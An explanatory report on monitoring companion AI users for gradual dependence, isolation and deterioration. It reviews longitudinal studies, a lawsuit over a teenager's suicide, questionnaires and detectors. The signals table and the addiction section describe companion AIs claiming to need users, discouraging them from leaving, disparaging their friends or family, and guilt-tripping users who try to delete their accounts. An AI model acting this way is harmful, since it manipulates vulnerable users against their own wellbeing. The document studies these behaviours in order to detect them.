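# Detecting slow-building harms across months of companion AI use

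## Companion AI and the harms that single conversations do not show

Companion AI is any conversational AI system that a person uses for sustained social or emotional interaction, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some people talk to such a system most evenings for months. Over that time, a user may come to depend on it more, see less of other people or grow more unwell, and the change can be so slow that no single conversation looks alarming. Detecting it requires comparing a person's recent weeks with their earlier ones, which is a different task from judging whether a single message is dangerous.

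Dana is an invented user, aged 31, who works at the front desk of a dental practice. She starts talking to a companion app in January, usually in bed before she sleeps, and rates her mood each night from 0 to 10. That month she writes about a difficult patient and a friend's new flat. In June she writes that she is tired, that work was fine and that it is nice to have someone to talk to. The app answers kindly both times. A reader could open any one of these conversations and find nothing to report, but her monthly figures do show cause for concern.

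| Month | Minutes per night (average) | Mentions of friends per week | Mood, 0 to 10 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 26 | 9 | 6.4 |
| February | 28 | 9 | 6.5 |
| March | 37 | 7 | 6.2 |
| April | 51 | 5 | 5.8 |
| May | 66 | 4 | 5.4 |
| June | 82 | 2 | 4.9 |

Dana's sessions grow by 56 minutes between January and June. Over roughly 150 nights, that is an average increase of about 22 seconds a night, while her sessions ordinarily vary by ten minutes or more from one night to the next. The reason for the change cannot be determined from these figures. She may have gone through a break-up, or she may have become depressed for reasons unrelated to the app and turned to it for comfort.

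### Who uses AI this way

Replika and Character.AI are built for companionship. Many people also use general assistants this way, and *Tool or Companion* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) counts ChatGPT and Claude alongside the dedicated apps. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people who open a general chatbot for a task turn to it for social and emotional support within a few days, some without intending to.

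In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Use for emotional support was more common among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among American teenagers, 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to survey figures cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

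Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots in these ways, so the 10% includes people who asked for advice once after a bad day. The number who keep it up for months, as Dana does, must be smaller, but Pew's survey did not measure it. Platform figures also include people who left long ago. The pending sale of Character.AI covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), but not every account belongs to an active user. About 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while Gottfried and colleagues place Character.AI among the products that about one in ten or fewer use, so monitoring only dedicated companion apps would probably miss a large part of companion use.

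### Dependence, isolation and deterioration

A monitor for someone like Dana could look for growing dependence, for isolation or for deterioration. These overlap, and people often treat them as one thing, so they need separate definitions.

Dependence grows as a user moves from emotional reliance on an AI toward emotional overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and help regulating their feelings. This reliance is not harmful in itself, and someone may feel real affection for a chatbot and live well. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. The user finds it hard to stop, has almost no other way to calm down, hands important decisions to the system or puts it ahead of the people in their life.

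This definition is based on the quality of the reliance and sets no limit on its amount. Nguyen and colleagues explain why by comparing companion AI with decision aids, programs that recommend an answer which a person can accept or reject. Overreliance on a decision aid is clear when a person accepts a wrong answer. Comfort has no wrong answer to check for, and a limit on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. The drawback of this definition is that compulsion and exclusivity are much harder to identify from a usage log than minutes of use.

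Deterioration is a lasting worsening in a user's symptoms, functioning or social contact, compared with that user's earlier state. Isolation, a lasting fall in a person's contact with other people, is one form of deterioration. It deserves its own measure because a person can gradually lose contact with friends while feeling no worse, or even better.

Relational harm is an adverse outcome that arises within or through a person's relationship with an AI. It differs from overreliance, which describes how someone relies on the system, and either can occur without the other. When the companion app Soulmate was about to close, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, and people can grieve without having been overreliant. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in far more conversations than they found signs of harm.

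Relational harm, unlike deterioration, is also defined by its cause. Dana's falling mood counts as deterioration if it lasts, whatever the cause, but it is relational harm only if her relationship with the app contributed. A monitor that follows one person over time may be able to show that she got worse. Showing that the app made her worse requires other evidence, above all a comparison with what would have happened without it. The app could have helped or harmed her, since Maurich Novelli and colleagues report that the effects of companion use include short-term relief of loneliness and better mood, as well as dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. A monitor that treated heavy use as harm would flag some people the app helps.

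### Why a check on one message misses slow change

Most safety tests for language models score a single reply, for instance on whether the model refuses a request for instructions on self-harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this works for risks fully present in one reply but misses those that build up across replies that are each benign. Suppose Dana writes that she would rather stay in and talk than go to a birthday party, and the app answers that a quiet evening sounds lovely. That answer is unobjectionable on its own. But if the app has given forty like it since March, it has been encouraging her to withdraw, and a test that scores each reply separately will pass all forty.

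Scoring a whole session adds context, but it can't show whether that session is unusual for the person. An 82-minute session is ordinary for some people but three times as long as Dana's used to be. A fixed limit of, say, two hours would flag people who have talked that long every night for years and are fine, and it would almost never flag Dana. The drop in how often she mentions her friends is even harder to spot, because no single message shows it. Someone has to count the mentions over weeks to see that they fell from nine to two.

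Single-message checks are still useful. A person who writes that they want to die needs a response immediately, and a method that averages over weeks would come too late. Long-term monitoring supplements crisis detection by covering people whose messages never trigger it.

Researchers have few records for studying gradual change. Hong Shen, who works on the Carnegie Mellon project, calls attachment "something that emerges over time". Lindahl reports that chatbot conversations are usually private, so the team has turned to court documents to see how people's relationships with chatbots develop.

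### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known of those court cases, and one of the earliest, began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal court summarised her allegations in an order of May 2025, which she later attached to her evidence to the US Senate, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

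Garcia alleges that her son began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted to it within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team. The Independent, reporting on the complaint, dates his withdrawal to May and adds that he was falling asleep in class. Garcia alleges that his mental health and schoolwork kept declining over the following months. A therapist he saw in November diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, but did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024.

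If that account is accurate, nobody saw all the evidence. His parents could see him withdraw from basketball and into his bedroom, the therapist could see symptoms, and the company had the conversations. But the case involved more than slow change. Garcia also testified that her son had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, which a check on single messages could have caught, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult.

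No court has tested these allegations. The 2025 order let most of the claims go forward, but at that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decides only whether they would support a case. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). On 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed it with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Moen (2026) notes in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the docket does not give the terms, and found that as of late October no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Character.AI had by then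 filed for bankruptcy, which its chief executive blamed on legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The platform is to continue under a new owner, according to the company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

### Comparing a person with themselves

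Within-person change is change in one person over time, as opposed to differences between people. A second hypothetical user, Carl, has talked to the same app for 90 minutes a night for two years, sees his friends every weekend and rates his mood at a steady 7. A ranking by minutes of use in June would put Carl above Dana, and it takes both users' histories to see that Dana is the one who has changed.

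To use a history, an analyst needs to estimate the user's normal level and variation from an early stretch of data, called the baseline period. Dana's baseline period is January and February, when her sessions average 27 minutes. Suppose their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is 12 minutes. A night of 51 minutes is then two standard deviations above her normal level. If her nights follow a bell curve, she will have a night at least that long about once in forty nights even when nothing is wrong.

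A monthly average of 51 minutes is more unusual than a single 51-minute night, because long and short nights largely cancel out over a month. If the nights were independent, the average of 30 of them would have a standard deviation of 12 divided by the square root of 30, or about 2.2 minutes, and her April average would be about eleven standard deviations above the baseline. The true number is lower, since nights are not independent and a bad week lengthens several in a row. Even so, a month of individually unremarkable nights can be strong evidence of change.

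Baselines taken from early use can mislead, particularly for companion AI. Some people start using a companion because they are already lonely or depressed. A monitor that treats their first two months as normal will not flag a problem as long as these users remain equally unwell. Others use the app heavily at first because it is new and then settle down, so a baseline from those early weeks is too high and can hide a later rise in use.

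### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches 100 users for six months, and careful interviews afterwards establish that 20 of them deteriorated. The monitor flagged 24 people.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, 16 of 24, or 67%. A person who has just received an alert will care most about positive predictive value, because it is the chance that the alert is right. It falls steeply when deterioration is rare among users.

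A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer than eight people but miss more than four of those who got worse. The table also doesn't show when each alert came, which is a serious gap for slow harms. An alert about Dana in late March and one in late June would each count as one correct flag, but the March alert leaves three more months in which to help her. The table also depends on the interviews or some other outside measure, because a company's own logs don't record who got worse.

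### The order of the task

The builder of a monitor first has to choose the outcome to detect, because every later step depends on it. For Dana, that means deciding whether to look for dependence, isolation or deterioration, and how large and lasting a change should count. The builder then picks signals that might carry information about that outcome, such as session length, mentions of friends or mood ratings. These signals are indirect, so the builder has to estimate Dana's actual state from them, with some margin of error, before checking whether it has moved outside her baseline range. The builder also has to decide how much evidence of a shift should trigger an alert, and so how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. Someone, or some part of the app, then has to respond to the alert in a way that helps Dana. The last step is to test whether users with the monitor fare better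 on the chosen outcome than similar users without it.

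## How reliance, loneliness and distress change over weeks and months of use

Anyone building a monitor for Dana needs to know how large changes in users tend to be, how fast they happen and how many people they affect. Researchers have followed chatbot users for anything from a week to a year, but most of their studies reveal little about gradual change. Pi and Hunter reviewed 17 studies of AI companionship, most of them self-described as longitudinal. According to the German research centre RC Trust, few of these tracked how behaviour or well-being changed over time, and most compared one measurement before with one after. Two measurements can show that a person got worse over six months, but not whether she declined steadily, as Dana did, or all at once after a bad week in April.

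### The first weeks

Early effects are often good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness, both in the moment and over a week, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. College students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without one. Human company may work better, though. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

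The largest experiment is a four-week randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, alongside an analysis of OpenAI's usage data. Participants agreed to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of them finished the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a deliberately engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life.

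The assigned version and topic had no significant effect on these outcomes. Phang and colleagues report some differences between groups, such as less loneliness with voice than with text, but only after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. That adjustment loses part of the benefit of randomising, because the version a person gets can affect how long they use it.

Heavier use, which participants chose for themselves, was associated with worse outcomes. When Phang and colleagues split the sample into ten equal groups by total time, the heaviest users had significantly less contact with other people by the end, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. People who spent longer with the chatbot were also lonelier. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, roughly what Dana spent on her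 app in February, before much had changed.

Across the whole sample, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either change would have happened anyway. But a monitor that tracked only loneliness would have recorded an improvement and missed the decline in socialising. Most of the variation in final loneliness was already present at the start. Initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, far larger than any effect of the chatbot.

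The Microsoft paper *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of emotional use directly. In it, 89 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about their feelings and relationships for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. All 149 answered a survey at the start and after each of the five weeks. In the active group, agreement that they felt attached to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points, and perceived empathy rose by about 26. The suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some of the rise may only mean that people did as the researchers asked.

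Self-reported dependence did not measurably increase in either group. Attachment can apparently grow within weeks without dependence also growing. A monitor that used attachment as a proxy for harm would therefore flag people who have simply come to like the chatbot.

Views of a chatbot can settle quickly too. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built for the study. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. They probably brought habits from their existing companions, so a newcomer might take longer. Still, this is a problem for a monitor with a two-month baseline period, because the relationship may already have formed by the end of it.

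### From three months to a year

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, starting in late 2024. Automatic classifiers marked conversations that contained emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. For each user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of marked conversations. The trend was flat or downward for most users and upward for a small number.

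The downward slopes may partly reflect how users were selected. They entered the group by being among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on a particular day, and people picked on an extreme day tend to look more ordinary afterwards. The rising slopes are also hard to interpret, because Phang and colleagues did not measure how these users felt over the three months or know what was happening in their lives. A rising line could reflect growing dependence or a recent bereavement.

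Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months, asking them how they felt. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys were four months apart and that 26% to 30% of participants in each had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. On average, participants used chatbots this way no more often at the end of the year than at the beginning.

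Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted loneliness on one measure but not on another. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

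The broad measure may respond too slowly to show a real change within four months. The result from the single question may also be due to chance, which is a real possibility in an exploratory analysis, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. The two measures also cover different things, since a person can feel cut off while having as many friends as before.

An average can also hide opposing effects. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026) reports a short study with three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly more socially anxious at the next survey, with standardised coefficients of about 0.16, and socially anxious students later became lonelier. But perceived support also directly predicted lower loneliness, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of support.

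*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the year-long study closest to Dana's situation. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion platform, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter had stopped. Among the 331 who continued, the number who mentioned companionship when describing their chatbots rose from 173 to 217.

People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. The standardised coefficient was 0.43, so other things being equal, someone one standard deviation above average in the first survey was 0.43 standard deviations above average in the second. People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person, but intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being.

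These effects are small. One standard deviation more interaction at follow-up was associated with about 0.08 standard deviations less well-being, which is far too little to identify which individual users are affected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced in-person contact mainly explains the link, but in their estimates contact accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08. The remaining 0.06 is larger, though not statistically significant. They also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell. Half of the original participants had used the platform for more than a year before the study began, so any early change was probably over.

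*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with the participants in the Microsoft experiment a year later, and 114 of the 149 replied. Problematic use was uncommon, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. The group that had spent five weeks talking to AI about their feelings no longer differed significantly from the other group on dependence, problematic use or loneliness. With so few participants, the comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, so a modest lasting effect is still possible.

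Suh and colleagues found that problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with frequency of use (0.44). People with stronger motivation to use AI, of whatever kind, also scored higher on problematic use a year later (standardised coefficient 0.37). Suh and colleagues recommend watching for a drift toward emotional use.

That is a plausible signal, but the study measured emotional use only once, at the same time as problematic use, so it did not track changes in anyone's use over time. The problematic-use questionnaire also derives from a scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the 0.69 may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

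Many participants did get worse over that year by one crude measure, the share reporting a mental health condition, which rose from 47% to 68%. Neither problematic use nor frequency of use was related to having a condition at the end of the year, so a monitor that tracked only heavy use would have been unlikely to identify the people who got worse.

It is still unclear whether harm builds slowly, because no study here measured people both frequently and over a long period. Chandra and colleagues surveyed participants weekly for five weeks, while Folk and Dunn surveyed them every four months for a year. On Folk and Dunn's schedule, Dana would have answered in January and May, and her decline would appear as a single drop. The rising tail in OpenAI's data and accounts such as Megan Garcia's are consistent with gradual harm in a minority of users. But the measured changes are small for most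 users, so deterioration linked to companion use is probably uncommon.

### Why heavy use does not establish harm

In several of these studies, heavier users did worse on at least one outcome. Reverse causation, self-selection and dropout can each produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show that the chatbot harmed them.

In reverse causation, the distress comes first and leads to the use. Folk and Dunn found this pattern in isolated people, who turned to chatbots more four months later. If Dana became depressed in March and started talking to the app for comfort, her longer sessions would be a symptom. They could still be a useful signal, since a detector only needs something that changes when she gets worse. The cause matters more when someone decides how to respond, because shortening her sessions might take away something that helps her.

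Self-selection means that people who choose heavy use already differ from those who don't. For example, a hospital porter on permanent night shifts is awake when his friends are asleep, so he talks to a companion more than most people do and sees his friends less. He would see them just as little without the app. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as initial loneliness, but a short questionnaire won't capture everything relevant about his circumstances. Comparing the porter with himself over time removes the effect of his shifts as long as they stay the same. If he moved to nights during the study, the move could both increase his use and reduce the time he spends with friends.

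Dropout distorts results when the people who leave a study differ from those who stay. Average agreement with a statement of satisfaction with life fell from 4.99 out of 7 in Zhang and colleagues' first survey to 4.41 in their second, but some unknown part of the fall reflects who answered. The first figure covers 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back, and people with lower well-being were more likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected their models for each person's estimated chance of returning, though no correction can fully account for reasons for leaving that they did not measure.

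| Study | Length | When participants answered | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial (Phang and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Start, weekly and end | 39% of 2,539 |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Start and weekly | 75% |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Every 4 months | 46% of 2,149 |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Start and end | 37% of 1,182 |
| Suh and colleagues | 12 months after the Microsoft experiment | Once more | 77% of 149 |

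The people a monitor most needs to follow can be the ones who drop out. Among the Microsoft participants, 74% of those who did not return had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. In the Character.AI study, the most intensive users were less likely to respond again. A monitor that relies on questionnaires will have the same weakness. If Dana stops rating her mood in May, an analyst who discards her incomplete record will lose the most important month of her data.

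Companion use is also sometimes associated with better outcomes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used chatbots for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. Among the companionship users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The study collected data at only one point in time, and its dependence index still needs validation. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. A rule that flagged lonely heavy users would flag many of the people who seem to benefit most.

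### The dispute over addiction

Researchers often take their questions about chatbot use from the study of addiction. Suh and colleagues describe how psychologists adapted criteria for substance and behavioural disorders to gaming, the internet and smartphones, and then to ChatGPT. The criteria include preoccupation, distress when the activity is unavailable, needing more of it to get the same satisfaction, loss of control, and damage to work or social life.

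Some researchers think chatbot use can meet the criteria for behavioural addiction. Neuroscience News describes a study that compared hundreds of users' experiences with six standard components of such addiction, including relapse after attempts to quit and conflict with work or relationships. The researchers partly blame design choices, such as messages that make people feel guilty when they try to delete their accounts. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 123 users of the companion app Replika, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

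These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but we can't tell from them how many. The Replika survey's participants came from social media groups for companion users, where the most involved users are likely to gather.

Other researchers object to the label itself. In a 2025 critique, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argue that intensive use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning. Before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther had cautioned against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when a person's control and daily functioning are intact. Suh and colleagues cite both.

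Much of the disagreement is about what the questions measure. A person who often thinks about an app, feels better after using it and would miss it if it vanished will score points on many addiction scales, but someone could give the same answers about a close friend. Measures of attachment have a similar problem. In psychology, attachment usually means a bond in which a person seeks out a particular figure when distressed, draws security from that figure and suffers when separated from it. Agreeing that one feels attached to ChatGPT is weak evidence of such a bond. To show a distinct addiction, researchers would also need to rule out depression, loneliness and general difficulty with internet use as better explanations for the behaviour.

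So far, the critics of an addiction diagnosis have the stronger case. But someone who keeps trying and failing to cut down, or who sleeps four hours a night because of late sessions, has a problem, whatever it is called. A monitor can check directly for loss of control, poor sleep and lost contact with other people without deciding whether the person is addicted. This approach fits the definition of emotional overreliance, which does not require a clinical disorder.

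### Which scales to use, and how often

Questionnaires already exist for most of the outcomes a monitor might track. Phang and colleagues used the first four scales in the table below. Research@SMU (2026), a Singapore Management University publication, reports that the AI Attachment Scale's developers validated it in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. The PHQ-9 is a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the PHQ-8 omits its question about suicidal thoughts.

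| Outcome | Scale | Format | Sensible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short UCLA Loneliness Scale | 8 items, each 1 to 4 | Monthly |
| Contact with other people | LSNS-6, the short Lubben Social Network Scale | 6 items, each 0 to 5 | Every one to three months |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 9 items, each 1 to 5 | Monthly |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items in the original | Monthly |
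| Attachment to AI | AI Attachment Scale | Questionnaire | Every few months |
| Depression | PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 | 8 or 9 items, each 0 to 3 | Every two to four weeks |
| Current mood | Single rating, as Dana gives | 0 to 10 | Daily |

The intervals are judgements, based mainly on the period each question covers. The PHQ covers the past two weeks, so weekly answers would overlap. The LSNS-6 covers how many relatives and friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month, so weekly answers would add very little. A mood rating covers only the present, so it can be collected daily.

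Validating a scale mostly shows that people who score high on it also score high on related measures at about the same time. For instance, people with higher scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale tend to report more depression and psychological distress. Using a scale to monitor someone over time requires separate evidence that the score changes when what it measures changes in that person.

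Measurement error also limits how soon a slow change becomes detectable. In the sample that Suh and colleagues followed, scores for problematic use had a standard deviation of 0.68 and a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would mean no random error. Multiplying 0.68 by the square root of 1 minus 0.87 gives a typical error of about 0.25 points in one person's score. Because both scores in a comparison contain this error, they must differ by about 0.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. If Dana's score rose by 0.1 points a month, it would take about seven months to change that much.

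Asking more often would shorten the wait. If Dana answered every week and the errors in her answers were independent, a trend line through her scores could detect the same rise after about four months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people remember what they answered last week and tend to repeat it. They also get tired of answering. Chandra and colleagues paid participants for each weekly survey, and a quarter still dropped out within five weeks. An app that asks unpaid users eleven questions every week would probably lose them faster, so it is better to give the full scales once a month, with the daily mood rating and perhaps one weekly question about control in between.

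## Signals in usage records and conversations

Questionnaires collect no data once people stop answering them, but a companion app records usage and conversations for as long as someone uses it. A monitor can examine when and how long a person uses the app, what the person writes and what the companion writes back. Each signal below could reflect a problem, but an innocent cause can produce the same pattern.

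| Source | Signal | What it could show | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | More frequent sessions | Growing dependence | The app sends more notifications |
| Usage | Longer sessions | Less time for other people | A switch from text to voice |
| Usage | Later nights | Lost sleep | Night shifts or a new baby |
| Usage | Quick returns after logging off | Difficulty stopping | A dropped connection |
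| User's messages | Claims that only the AI understands them | Exclusive reliance | Affectionate exaggeration |
| User's messages | Deference on personal decisions | Reduced autonomy | A month with an unusually hard decision |
| User's messages | Distress when the AI is absent | Compulsive reliance | An outage that erased a long shared history |
| User's messages | Fewer mentions of other people | Isolation | A new hobby to talk about |
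| Companion's messages | Claims to need the user | Pressure to keep talking | A character the user designed to be needy |
| Companion's messages | Replies that discourage leaving | Longer use than the user intended | A routine closing question |
| Companion's messages | Disparaging friends or family | Encouragement to withdraw | Support for someone whose partner mistreats them |

### Usage records

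Usage records are the easiest of these signals to use, because nobody has to interpret a message. They are also the best place to look for compulsion. If Dana logs off at midnight but returns at 12:10 and again at 12:30, she may be finding it hard to stop, even if she never mentions it.

The app prompts some sessions, though. If it starts messaging Dana more often, her sessions may increase for that reason alone, so a monitor should separate the sessions she opens unprompted from those that follow a notification. Gaps in use are also ambiguous. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the histories of ten companion users in *RealCompanion*. One user wrote on 19 of 101 days and another wrote on all 111 days, so a silent week would be normal for the first but a marked change for the second.

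People's habits also change as they get used to a system. In a 14-day trial of a companion, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that messages got shorter by about 4% a day, from an average of 39 characters in the first week to 28 in the second, while sessions stayed at about four a day. Familiarity probably explains the shorter messages, but a monitor that treated short messages as a sign of low mood would have flagged many of these users.

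A narrowing range of topics is just as ambiguous. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracked users through large collections of chatbot logs. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot made 10% to 30% fewer distinct kinds of request by the end of their histories, while less active users in another collection, WildChat, made more kinds. If Dana stops asking for recipes and only talks about her day, she may just have learned what she likes using the app for.

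Time of night should also be compared with a person's own habits. A rule about use after 1 a.m. would flag the hospital porter every week because he works night shifts. A better measure is how far his last session has moved from his usual bedtime.

### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Usage records can't show whether someone has handed an important decision to a chatbot or stopped wanting to see friends. To detect these changes, a monitor has to read what the user writes, and it needs definitions of what to look for. Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks defines 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 relational harms.

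The transcripts were conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to the earlier survey by Hwang and colleagues. Removing 41 that contained only storytelling left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people coded each transcript message by message, and a label was kept only if most of them agreed. Grief that a user merely described to the chatbot did not count as relational harm.

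At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The behaviours occurred in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The table lists all 14 behaviours, with the best F1 score that any automatic detector reached for each. F1 combines sensitivity and precision (positive predictive value) into a number from 0 to 1.

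| Behaviour | Transcripts, of 114 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its advice on personal matters | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Defers to it on feelings or major decisions | 13 | 0.93 |
| Changes mood visibly in response to it | 9 | 0.91 |
| Is distressed when it falls out of its role | 8 | 0.77 |
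| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less need to talk to others | 5 | 0.00 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 4 | 1.00 |
| Treats it as part of their identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it or being apart from it | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0.00 |

The two most common behaviours were treating the AI as a companion and sharing private matters with it, both intended uses of companion apps. Exclusivity and compulsion, which are central to the definition of overreliance, appeared in only a few transcripts. The 63.2% figure therefore does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these users were overreliant.

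The coders recorded 117 instances of harm, most often negative emotions (37) and dependency (19). Some were brief, as when a man who had just told Replika about his wife's affair became angry because it asked for his name. An episode like this is upsetting but does not show deterioration. Thirteen of the 35 types of harm never appeared, including isolation, social exclusion and depression. Users may well have experienced these without typing anything about them.

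Overreliance behaviours often occurred alongside harms, partly because their definitions overlap. For example, the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence on the AI was dependency, which covers much the same thing.

The data provide very little evidence about change over time. Among the 63 donors whose histories had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, and contained two sessions. A few very long histories raised the average to 92 days. The taxonomy is therefore a good guide to what overreliance can look like in a message, but a study would need to follow people for longer to show whether the behaviours build up over months or come before harm.

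### How well models detect the behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate yes-or-no detector for each behaviour by giving a language model a definition, the message in question and up to five messages on either side. A monitor that runs once a week can use the later messages, but one that must react immediately can't. They tested three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, with several kinds of prompt, and required an F1 of at least 0.70 as well as balanced performance. At least one combination of model and prompt met both requirements for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best scores are probably somewhat too high because they were selected from many combinations tested on the same data.

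No detector found any example of a user feeling less need to talk to others or returning compulsively. This is the most important gap for a monitor like Dana's, because these behaviours are the closest to isolation and compulsion. However, the coders had found only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few to show that models can't recognise them. More examples might make the first detectable. Usage records are a better place to look for compulsive return, because it depends on what happens between sessions.

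The test also made precision look better than it would be in practice. It gave each detector one positive example for every four negatives, which allowed a fair comparison between common and rare behaviours. In the real conversations, users showed emotional dependence in only about 14 of every 1,000 messages. The best detector for that behaviour found 78% of the positive examples, and 79% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the negatives. At those rates, in 1,000 real messages it would find 11 of the 14 cases and wrongly flag about 50 other messages, so only 18% of its flags would be correct.

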